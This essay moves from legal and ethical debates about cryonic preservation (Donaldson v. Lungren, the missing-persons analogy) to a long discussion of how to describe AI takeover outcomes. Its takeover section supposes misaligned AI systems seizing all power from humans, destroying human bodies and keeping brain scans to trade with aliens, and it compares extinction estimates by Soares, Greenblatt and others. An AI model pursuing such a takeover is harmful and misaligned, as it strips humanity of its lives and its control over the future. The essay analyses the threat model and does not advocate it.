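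Superior Court Judge Ronald Stevens rejected the petition that September. He said it would be a "giant step" from letting terminally ill patients refuse treatment to letting technicians freeze a living man. The state's lawyer said Donaldson was free to shoot himself in the heart, but that if cryonicists did it for him, it would be "murder one".

On appeal, Donaldson's lawyers, Ashworth and Epstein, argued in *The Donaldson Case* that California's right to privacy covered his request. Donaldson also argued that the line between refusing treatment and suicide is a fiction, because a doctor who disconnects a ventilator causes a death too.

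The Court of Appeal ruled against Donaldson. In *Donaldson v. Lungren*, Gilbert (1992) wrote that when a doctor stops treatment, the illness it held back takes its course, whereas here "a third person will simply kill Donaldson". The court accepted that he could take his own life and found his reasons persuasive. But it held that the state has to protect people from pressure to die, and that a helper's motives are very hard to check. Donaldson compared himself to a disabled voter who needs help to reach the polling booth. The court replied that the state wants people to vote and has no reason to prevent such help. It left the wider question to the legislature.

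Nobody in the case denied that preservation would legally kill Donaldson. He stated in his complaint that his circulation and all his brain functions would stop irreversibly. A follower of Merkle would say he should not have conceded that the loss was irreversible. But the court's worry about people who help someone die did not depend on this concession, because someone pressured by relatives into endless storage loses as much as someone pressured into suicide.

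*Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* applies the traditional rule that an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if, among other things, the bad effect is not the means to the good one and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one. Donaldson's helpers would have met the first condition, since his death would not have helped them save his brain. According to the paper, they probably would not have met the second, because cryonics is so unlikely to work, though a dying patient may have little to lose.

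Minerva and Sandberg offer a way to work out how much a patient has to lose. By their rule, early preservation is rational only if the good years she gives up, divided by the good years she might gain, come to less than the probability of success. With a 1 per cent chance of ten more years, she should give up no more than a tenth of a year. (For 80 more years they put the limit at 8 years, but their rule gives 0.8.)

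In 1990 Donaldson's doctors expected him to live about three more years. With the invented figures used for Ruth, the ratio is 3/50, or 6 per cent. This is below the 10 per cent chance of success, so preservation looks like a good bet if waiting would ruin his brain. It looks like a bad bet if the chance of success is 1 per cent. But his cancer went into remission and he lived until 2006, when cryonicists preserved him. Sixteen years out of fifty is 32 per cent, well above 10 per cent, so he was probably lucky to lose his case. The rule is sensible, but a patient can be misled by her doctors' forecast as easily as by her hopes for cryonics.

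Since then, a few patients have found legal ways to choose when they die. Kim Suozzi, who learned in 2011 that she had a brain tumour, stopped eating and drinking so that a team could preserve her sooner. According to *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, it took her eleven days to die. *Frozen Bodies and Future Imaginaries* reports that Norman Hardy, preserved in October 2018, was the first person to enter storage after using California's End of Life Option Act. The Act lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to patients who are likely to die within six months. It would not have helped Donaldson in 1990, and it does not let a cryonics team begin preservation while the patient is alive.

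### Living, dead or missing

Ettinger wanted the law to treat frozen people as living citizens who own property and pay taxes. In *The Brain Dead and Frozen*, Hughes explains why cryonicists might not want this. When a woman is declared dead, her body can go to Alcor as an anatomical gift, and her life insurance can pay for her storage. If the law counted frozen people as living, she could choose preservation as a treatment before her heart stopped, but her insurer would have no reason to pay.

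Hughes compares people in storage to missing soldiers, which suggests how the law might handle stored people's property. Under the Uniform Probate Code, a model law that many American states follow, a court can declare someone dead after she has been missing for five years, though it may wait longer if there is good evidence that she is alive. If she comes home after her heirs have divided up her property, most states protect the heirs. Hughes expects courts to treat the frozen in much the same way, counting them as dead so that their families can get on with their affairs, until the first revival shows that the chance of return is greater than zero.

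The comparison works better for property than for deciding who is dead. Five years of silence from a missing sailor is evidence that he has drowned, because a living man would probably have written home. Ruth's silence is not evidence of anything, since everyone in storage is silent. The lack of a revival so far does not show that the chance of revival is zero, though a first success would greatly raise the estimate.

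Hughes expects the frozen to gain protection as revival becomes more likely. He uses an idea from Halperin's novel *The First Immortal*, that malicious thawing might not count as murder but would be a more serious offence the better the victim's chance of recovery. This fits the deprivation account well, since thawing Ruth destroys five expected years of life if she has a 10 per cent chance of 50 good years, but only six expected months if her chance is 1 per cent.

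But the keepers' intentions also matter in Hughes's test, and he asks what point there would be in calling a frozen person alive if she is going to drift through space for ever. Calling her alive may do very little for her own welfare. However, the test is dangerous as a rule for keepers, because a keeper could weaken Ruth's protection against himself just by deciding never to wake her. Her protection should depend on whether anyone could revive her, whatever her present keeper intends.

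The law could settle Ruth's property separately. Mullock and Romanis point out that the uncertainty of present law on preserving the dead may lead to conflict with living relatives. One solution would be for Ruth's children to inherit on the day a doctor declares her dead, except for what she has put in trust for her storage and return. They would own her house but have no right to thaw her. If she woke, she could ask a court to restore her legal existence, as people wrongly declared dead sometimes do, but she could not demand the house back.

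## How to describe an AI takeover that keeps people as records

So far Ruth's keepers have lived among other people, who could question what they did with her. Writers on AI risk discuss a case in which nobody is left to do so. In what they call a takeover, misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their developers never intended, seize effectively all power from humans. The AIs scan people's brains, then cover the Earth with industry and destroy every human body. They keep the files but run nobody.

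The usual explanation for keeping the files is trade. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, has imagined an AI whose only goal is to get paperclips. It might save scans of human brains in case it later met aliens who would trade paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might then give the people in the scans a small part of the universe to live in. Soares still describes this AI as having killed us.

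Suppose that storing the files takes almost none of the AI's resources, that it has some motive to keep them, and that each scan is good enough for someone to recover the person. (Nobody can scan a human brain this well today.) Under Merkle's criterion, none of the eight billion people in the files is dead, but if people are organisms, they are all dead. Anyone describing in one sentence what the AI did to humanity must therefore choose between these views or find words that avoid the choice.

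### A step most people would call death

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), a LessWrong forum post, for people who expect an indifferent AI to leave them alone. He argues that such an AI would have uses for the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and that taking humans apart would be easier than making sure they never built a rival. Scans came up only in the comments, after the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the chance of a takeover killing billions of people was more like 50 per cent than 99.

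Soares agreed that an AI could plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he thought that people who ask why an AI would kill them want to know why it wouldn't ignore them, trade with them or care about them, and he wanted to answer that first. He also saw no plausible future in which humanity avoided something he would squarely call death. He allowed for "exotic afterlives", such as restoration by aliens, but felt no need to mention them in his warnings. He pointed out that most people profess to believe in an afterlife but don't bring it up when they warn their friends of lethal dangers.

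The comparison is fair up to a point, since a warning can leave out what the speaker thinks might follow death. But an AI that scans people does so in this world, as part of the event the warning describes. Similarly, a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation will probably kill her doesn't need to discuss an afterlife, but should probably tell her if the hospital plans to preserve her brain.

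Soares returned to the subject in a 2025 reply to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He doubted that an AI would sell backups of people to aliens, because that seemed too specific to be likely. He also expected most versions of this outcome to include a step that most people would call death. He added that the ordinary concept of death becomes unreliable in such cases, and asked what we should say if aliens bought several copies of someone, or first ran her in a zoo billions of years later, or distorted her mind before restoring her. He thought these cases were "exotic enough and death-flavored enough" that he didn't need to add a caveat when explaining the basic danger, though he was happy to acknowledge the possibility.

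Soares is probably right that most people would call the destruction of their bodies death. But people sometimes withdraw the word when someone comes back, as the Iowa court did when it told Benjamin Schreiber that he was plainly not dead. If aliens ran the scans and the people who woke up remembered their lives, many onlookers would say that those people had survived, although anyone who doubts that an emulation can be the original person would disagree. Soares's claim about ordinary usage is most convincing for scans that nobody ever runs, because nothing would then lead people to withdraw the word.

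### Greenblatt's definitions

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates how many people a takeover would kill and defines "death" and "extinction" in unusual detail. If an AI uploads someone (digitises and emulates her brain), he counts her as dead unless she consents or would be fine with it on reflection. She counts as dead even if she objects only because she strongly dislikes what happens to her afterwards. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent, either in a way that they would consider as bad as death or so much that they become extremely different. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of the AI.

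He uses "extinction" to mean that every human in this universe is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He makes an exception for humans who decide, with full information, to stop existing or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. That adds about 26 percentage points, so he concludes that about half of the people now living would die in expectation. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. The subtitle of the version on the website of his employer, Redwood Research, includes the claim that literal extinction "seems unlikely".

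His definition of death is useful for counting outcomes that people would dread as much as death, but it is strange as a definition of death itself. It counts a woman as dead if she wakes up as an emulation and hates it. If the emulation is Ruth, she has not died, however badly the AI has treated her. If it is someone else, Ruth's consent could not have kept her alive. Consent matters a great deal to whether the AI wronged Ruth, but it cannot determine whether the emulation is Ruth.

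Consent would also be hard to assess after a takeover. One commenter on the notes imagines an AI manoeuvring people into a choice between death, a modest life in their bodies and a life a thousand times better as uploads. The commenter thinks most people would choose uploading on reflection, but calls their consent ambiguous at best.

The definitions do not clearly cover the people in the files. Greenblatt describes uploading as digitising and emulating a brain, and an AI that runs nobody has only done the first. It is also hard to know what these people would accept on reflection, because none of them can reflect. An AI could find out by running them, but then they would no longer be people who had never been run. The 300-year limit is also a problem, because if the AI first runs the files in year 400 and the people in them are pleased, it is unclear whether humanity was extinct in year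 300.

A commenter on Soares's 2023 post did not count it as killing if an AI preserved everyone's brains cryonically and revived them later, or if it let people live a normal lifespan but did not let human civilisation continue after that. The commenter put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and the chance that it then kills everyone at two in three, which gives about a 33 per cent chance that everyone is killed. The commenter later lowered these estimates.

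The two sets of rules can give opposite answers. Suppose an AI stops people from having children but lets everyone now alive grow old in peace. It has killed nobody under the commenter's rule, but humanity is extinct under Greenblatt's, because everyone is dead within 300 years as a result of the takeover. Or suppose an AI preserves everyone's brains without asking and later revives people as emulations in a zoo they loathe. The commenter would presumably say it had not killed them, while Greenblatt would count them all as dead. The 33 per cent and Greenblatt's 25 per cent are therefore estimates of different things. A forecast that gives no rule is even harder to use, because each reader will supply a different one.

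### Paused uploads

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes points out that an AI could keep humans as uploads without running them, since paused uploads use fewer resources. The AI might unpause them if it met another AI that valued biological minds. The commenter calls this "effectively the same as being dead", because such a meeting is extremely unlikely.

According to one reply, paused uploads do count as dead if nobody ever unpauses them, but an AI with any motive to run them probably would run at least some, because doing so would take almost no resources on a cosmic scale.

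The first commenter has given a good reason to think that the people in the files have lost nearly everything, but not that they are already dead. A drowning man with only a tiny chance of rescue is still alive, and the crew of the lost spaceship were still in suspension after their clock failed. The reply avoids this mistake by making death depend on what actually happens, but it therefore has the difficulty with permanence. Forecasters can tolerate this because they can wait for the outcome, but the reply's criterion would not help anyone who found the files in year 100 and had to decide whether to erase them.

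However little compute it took to run the stored people, the AI would still need a motive to do so, and its motive for keeping the files may be a different one. A person may keep old letters for decades without reading them, even though reading them would take little effort. Another commenter suggests that some buyers might prefer a pristine copy of humanity in stasis. This would give the AI a reason to keep one copy that nobody had run, but it could still run a second copy for some other purpose. So the reply is right that even a small interest in running people might be enough, at least if the buyers do not insist on owning the only copy.

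An AI could run people for bad reasons as well as good ones. It might run them to question them, experiment on them or show a buyer that the files work. Some people would rather stay in storage than wake up for that. If we learned that the AI had run the files, we would know that there were people with experiences again, but not whether being run was good for them.

### A hundred takeovers

How much these definitions matter depends on how often a takeover would leave records but no living people. Suppose that there are 100 takeovers, with these invented results:

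- 20 leave no people and no records.
- 10 leave only records, and in 2 of these somebody later runs the people in them.
- 70 leave at least some people living in their bodies.

If the records are also complete and a running emulation would be the original person, the chance of extinction given a takeover depends on what must be gone for humanity to count as extinct.

| Humanity is extinct if | Takeovers that count | Chance of extinction |
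|---|---|---|
| No human bodies are left | 20 + 10 | 30% |
| No human bodies are left and nobody is ever run | 20 + 8 | 28% |
| Everyone is dead by Merkle's test | 20 | 20% |

Three forecasters could therefore agree about what happens in all 100 takeovers and still publish three different figures. Greenblatt's definitions could produce a fourth. If the people were content in one of the two takeovers where somebody ran them, but hated being run in the other, he would add that other takeover to the 28 and get 29 per cent.

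The middle figure depends on how likely somebody is to run the records. If that chance is p, the probability of extinction is 20 + 10 × (1 − p) per cent. The commenter thinks paused uploads would almost certainly stay paused, which puts p near zero and the probability at about 30 per cent. The person who replied expects somebody to run them, and a p of 0.9 would give 21 per cent. They agree about what death is in this case, so the nine-point difference comes entirely from what they expect the AI to do.

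If the scans were too coarse to identify anyone in four of the ten takeovers that leave only records, the lowest extinction figure, which uses Merkle's test, would rise from 20 to 24 per cent, while the figure based on bodies would stay at 30 per cent.

The gap between the highest and lowest figures cannot be larger than the share of takeovers that leave only records, here 10 per cent. This explains why some people care about the definition much more than others. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would take an AI only slightly more resources than uploading them, so an AI that cared enough to do one would often do the other. He writes that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths doesn't change his numbers much. A commenter who disagrees thinks an AI is much more likely to store people digitally or upload them than to give them good lives in their bodies. If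 25 takeovers left only records and 5 left nothing, the chance of extinction would still be 30 per cent when judged by bodies, but only 5 per cent by Merkle's test.

Greenblatt has since become less optimistic. In a later comment, he estimated a chance of perhaps 35 per cent that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something equally bad to them. He wrote that much of the change in his views came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

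Merkle's test gives 20 per cent only on the assumption that a species is not extinct until all its members are dead. Someone could accept the test for persons but reject that assumption. If the last frogs of a species died and a laboratory still had their frozen cells, biologists would normally call the species extinct, even if they hoped to bring it back. Similarly, *Homo sapiens* might be extinct as a species of animal while eight billion persons were not yet dead. "Extinct" would then be the right word in 30 of the 100 takeovers, but it would no longer imply that everyone had died.

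### Whether "everyone dies" is misleading

Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky have often warned that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post argues that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares cares more about the galaxies. The commenter writes that if an AI would not almost certainly kill us, it would be "deceptive rhetoric" to say that it would in order to win over people with different priorities. The commenter compares this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

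Soares rejected the charge. He had written the post to explain what an indifferent AI would do, and had acknowledged that it takes a further argument to show that an AI would be indifferent. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones.

In a later exchange with Christiano, he was somewhat persuaded by a narrower complaint, that it might mislead people to leave out the possibility of somebody later running stored backups of their brains. He considered adding footnotes to say that "everyone dies" did not rule out a later simulation, though he thought most people would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies, even if a backup was later run. Christiano replied that the distinction mattered if an AI cared about people just enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on them. If it would spend a billionth, he did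 not think humans had to die at all.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, thought that most reasonable people would consider "some humans may be kept as brain scans", who could be subjected to any cruelty, equivalent to everyone being killed or worse, and would regard the distinction as nitpicking. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that Greenblatt was mostly talking about people who get a solar system or two and live decent lives there. Another participant in the discussion noted that "killed or worse" is a different claim from "killed". Somebody also observed that when people say an AI might not kill literally everyone, some mean brain states on a hard drive and others mean survivors living normally on Earth.

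That observation explains much of the dispute, because the critics object both that "everyone dies" leaves out the people who survive in their bodies and that it leaves out the records. In the invented example, saying that a takeover kills everyone is wrong by any definition in 70 cases out of 100, while the records affect only 10. If a speaker privately expects survivors in most takeovers, leaving them out is seriously misleading. But if she sincerely thinks survivors are very unlikely, as Soares does, her critics should dispute her probability instead of accusing her of dishonesty.

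Leaving out the records is a smaller fault. Someone who hears "everyone dies" will conclude that her body will be destroyed and that she will never see her children again, and she will be right about both if nobody runs the files. Someone stored forever loses as much as someone killed on the same day. But a listener who has signed up for cryonics would want to know about the scans, and others might dread being run by an AI more than dying. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks that many people, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on, would find uploading more frightening than death.

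All these claims about what most people would say are guesses. A commenter on the notes suggested polling people, but nobody in these exchanges cites a survey. Until somebody conducts one, it is safer not to rely on the listener's idea of death. Yudkowsky has said that he sometimes mentions the possibility of being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later. This takes only a clause, so an article or a talk has room for it, though a slogan may not.

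### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Soares, Greenblatt and Christiano agree that a takeover would be terrible even if it killed nobody, because humans would lose control of their future. Philosophers call a lasting loss of most of humanity's future an existential catastrophe. Extinction would cause such a loss, but so would an AI that let people live and never gave them back any power.

In the example, the probability of extinction is 20, 28 or 30 per cent, while the probability of existential catastrophe might be close to 100 per cent. The ten takeovers that leave only records count as existential catastrophes whether the people in them are dead, suspended or neither. Running a few of these people in a zoo would not change this. Even running all of them would not be enough by itself, since the files contain only people who were alive at the time of the takeover, not the children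 they would have had or anything later generations would have built. If aliens woke everyone up and gave them one star, humanity would have a future again, but only a small part of the one it lost.

Soares has not tried hard to work out whether people would end up on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo or nowhere, because he thinks the answer matters little compared with losing the rest of the reachable universe. That is a reasonable view about priorities, but it doesn't justify calling every case "extinction". A person deciding how worried to be about her children has a good reason to ask which case is likely.

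*The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that a takeover would destroy most of the future's value. It argues that an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to build a civilisation, whereas AIs that took over might fill the universe with intelligent beings whose lives had great moral value. The essay takes the view of a utilitarian who cares about the whole long-term future, and to whom it matters little whether those beings are human. If this is right, a takeover could end humanity's control and still be a much smaller loss to the world than the asteroid. Whether the AIs' lives would be valuable is a difficult question, but whether the stored people are dead has little bearing on it, because a few billion files are a tiny part of such a future.

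Biological extinction can also happen without a catastrophe. If everyone freely chose to become something very unlike a human being, the species would disappear, but its descendants might have an excellent future. Greenblatt's estimate excludes this case because he makes an exception for informed choices.

### Four facts to report

"Doom" causes even more confusion than "extinction". *Varieties of Doom* complains that people use the word for many outcomes, some not as bad as death and some worse, but respond to all of them with the fear of death. A commenter on Soares's post was unsure whether "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the risk, meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying or of bad outcomes in general.

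Anyone who describes or forecasts a takeover could avoid most of these problems by reporting four facts:

1. **Bodies.** How many people are still alive in their own bodies?
2. **Records.** Whose brains has the AI preserved or scanned, and is the information good enough for someone to recover them?
3. **Running.** Is anyone in the records being run, or will anyone be, and in what conditions?
4. **Control.** Who decides whether to run, copy, change or erase the records, and what do they intend?

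For example, a report might state that no living human bodies remain, and that the AI has good scans of six billion people but none of the other two billion. It might add that the AI has never run any of the scans, has sole control of the files, and plans to sell them. A follower of Merkle would conclude that two billion people are dead, and someone who thinks that people are organisms would conclude that all eight billion are, but both could accept everything in the report. They would disagree about "humanity is extinct" and "six billion people survived", and neither statement covers the planned sale.

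A report should describe the condition of the records separately from who controls them. An AI that firmly intends never to run anyone has taken away nearly all of the stored people's prospects, but it has not damaged their files, and somebody else might one day capture them. A rescuer who reads that these people are dead may not look for the files, while a reader who sees them called survivors may assume they are safe, although the AI could erase them at any time.

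A forecaster can report probabilities in the same way, rather than giving a single figure for extinction. She could give 20 per cent for no people and no records, 8 per cent for records that nobody ever runs, 2 per cent for records that somebody later runs, and 70 per cent for people still living in their bodies. Readers can then add up whichever cases they count as extinction. She should give a separate figure for the chance that humans permanently lose control of their future, because that could happen in any of the four cases.

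Four numbers are harder to remember than one, and most newspapers will print only one. The best choice is probably the chance that no human being is left alive in a body, which is 30 per cent in the example. Whether that has happened doesn't depend on any view about personal identity, or on whether aliens buy the files a billion years later.
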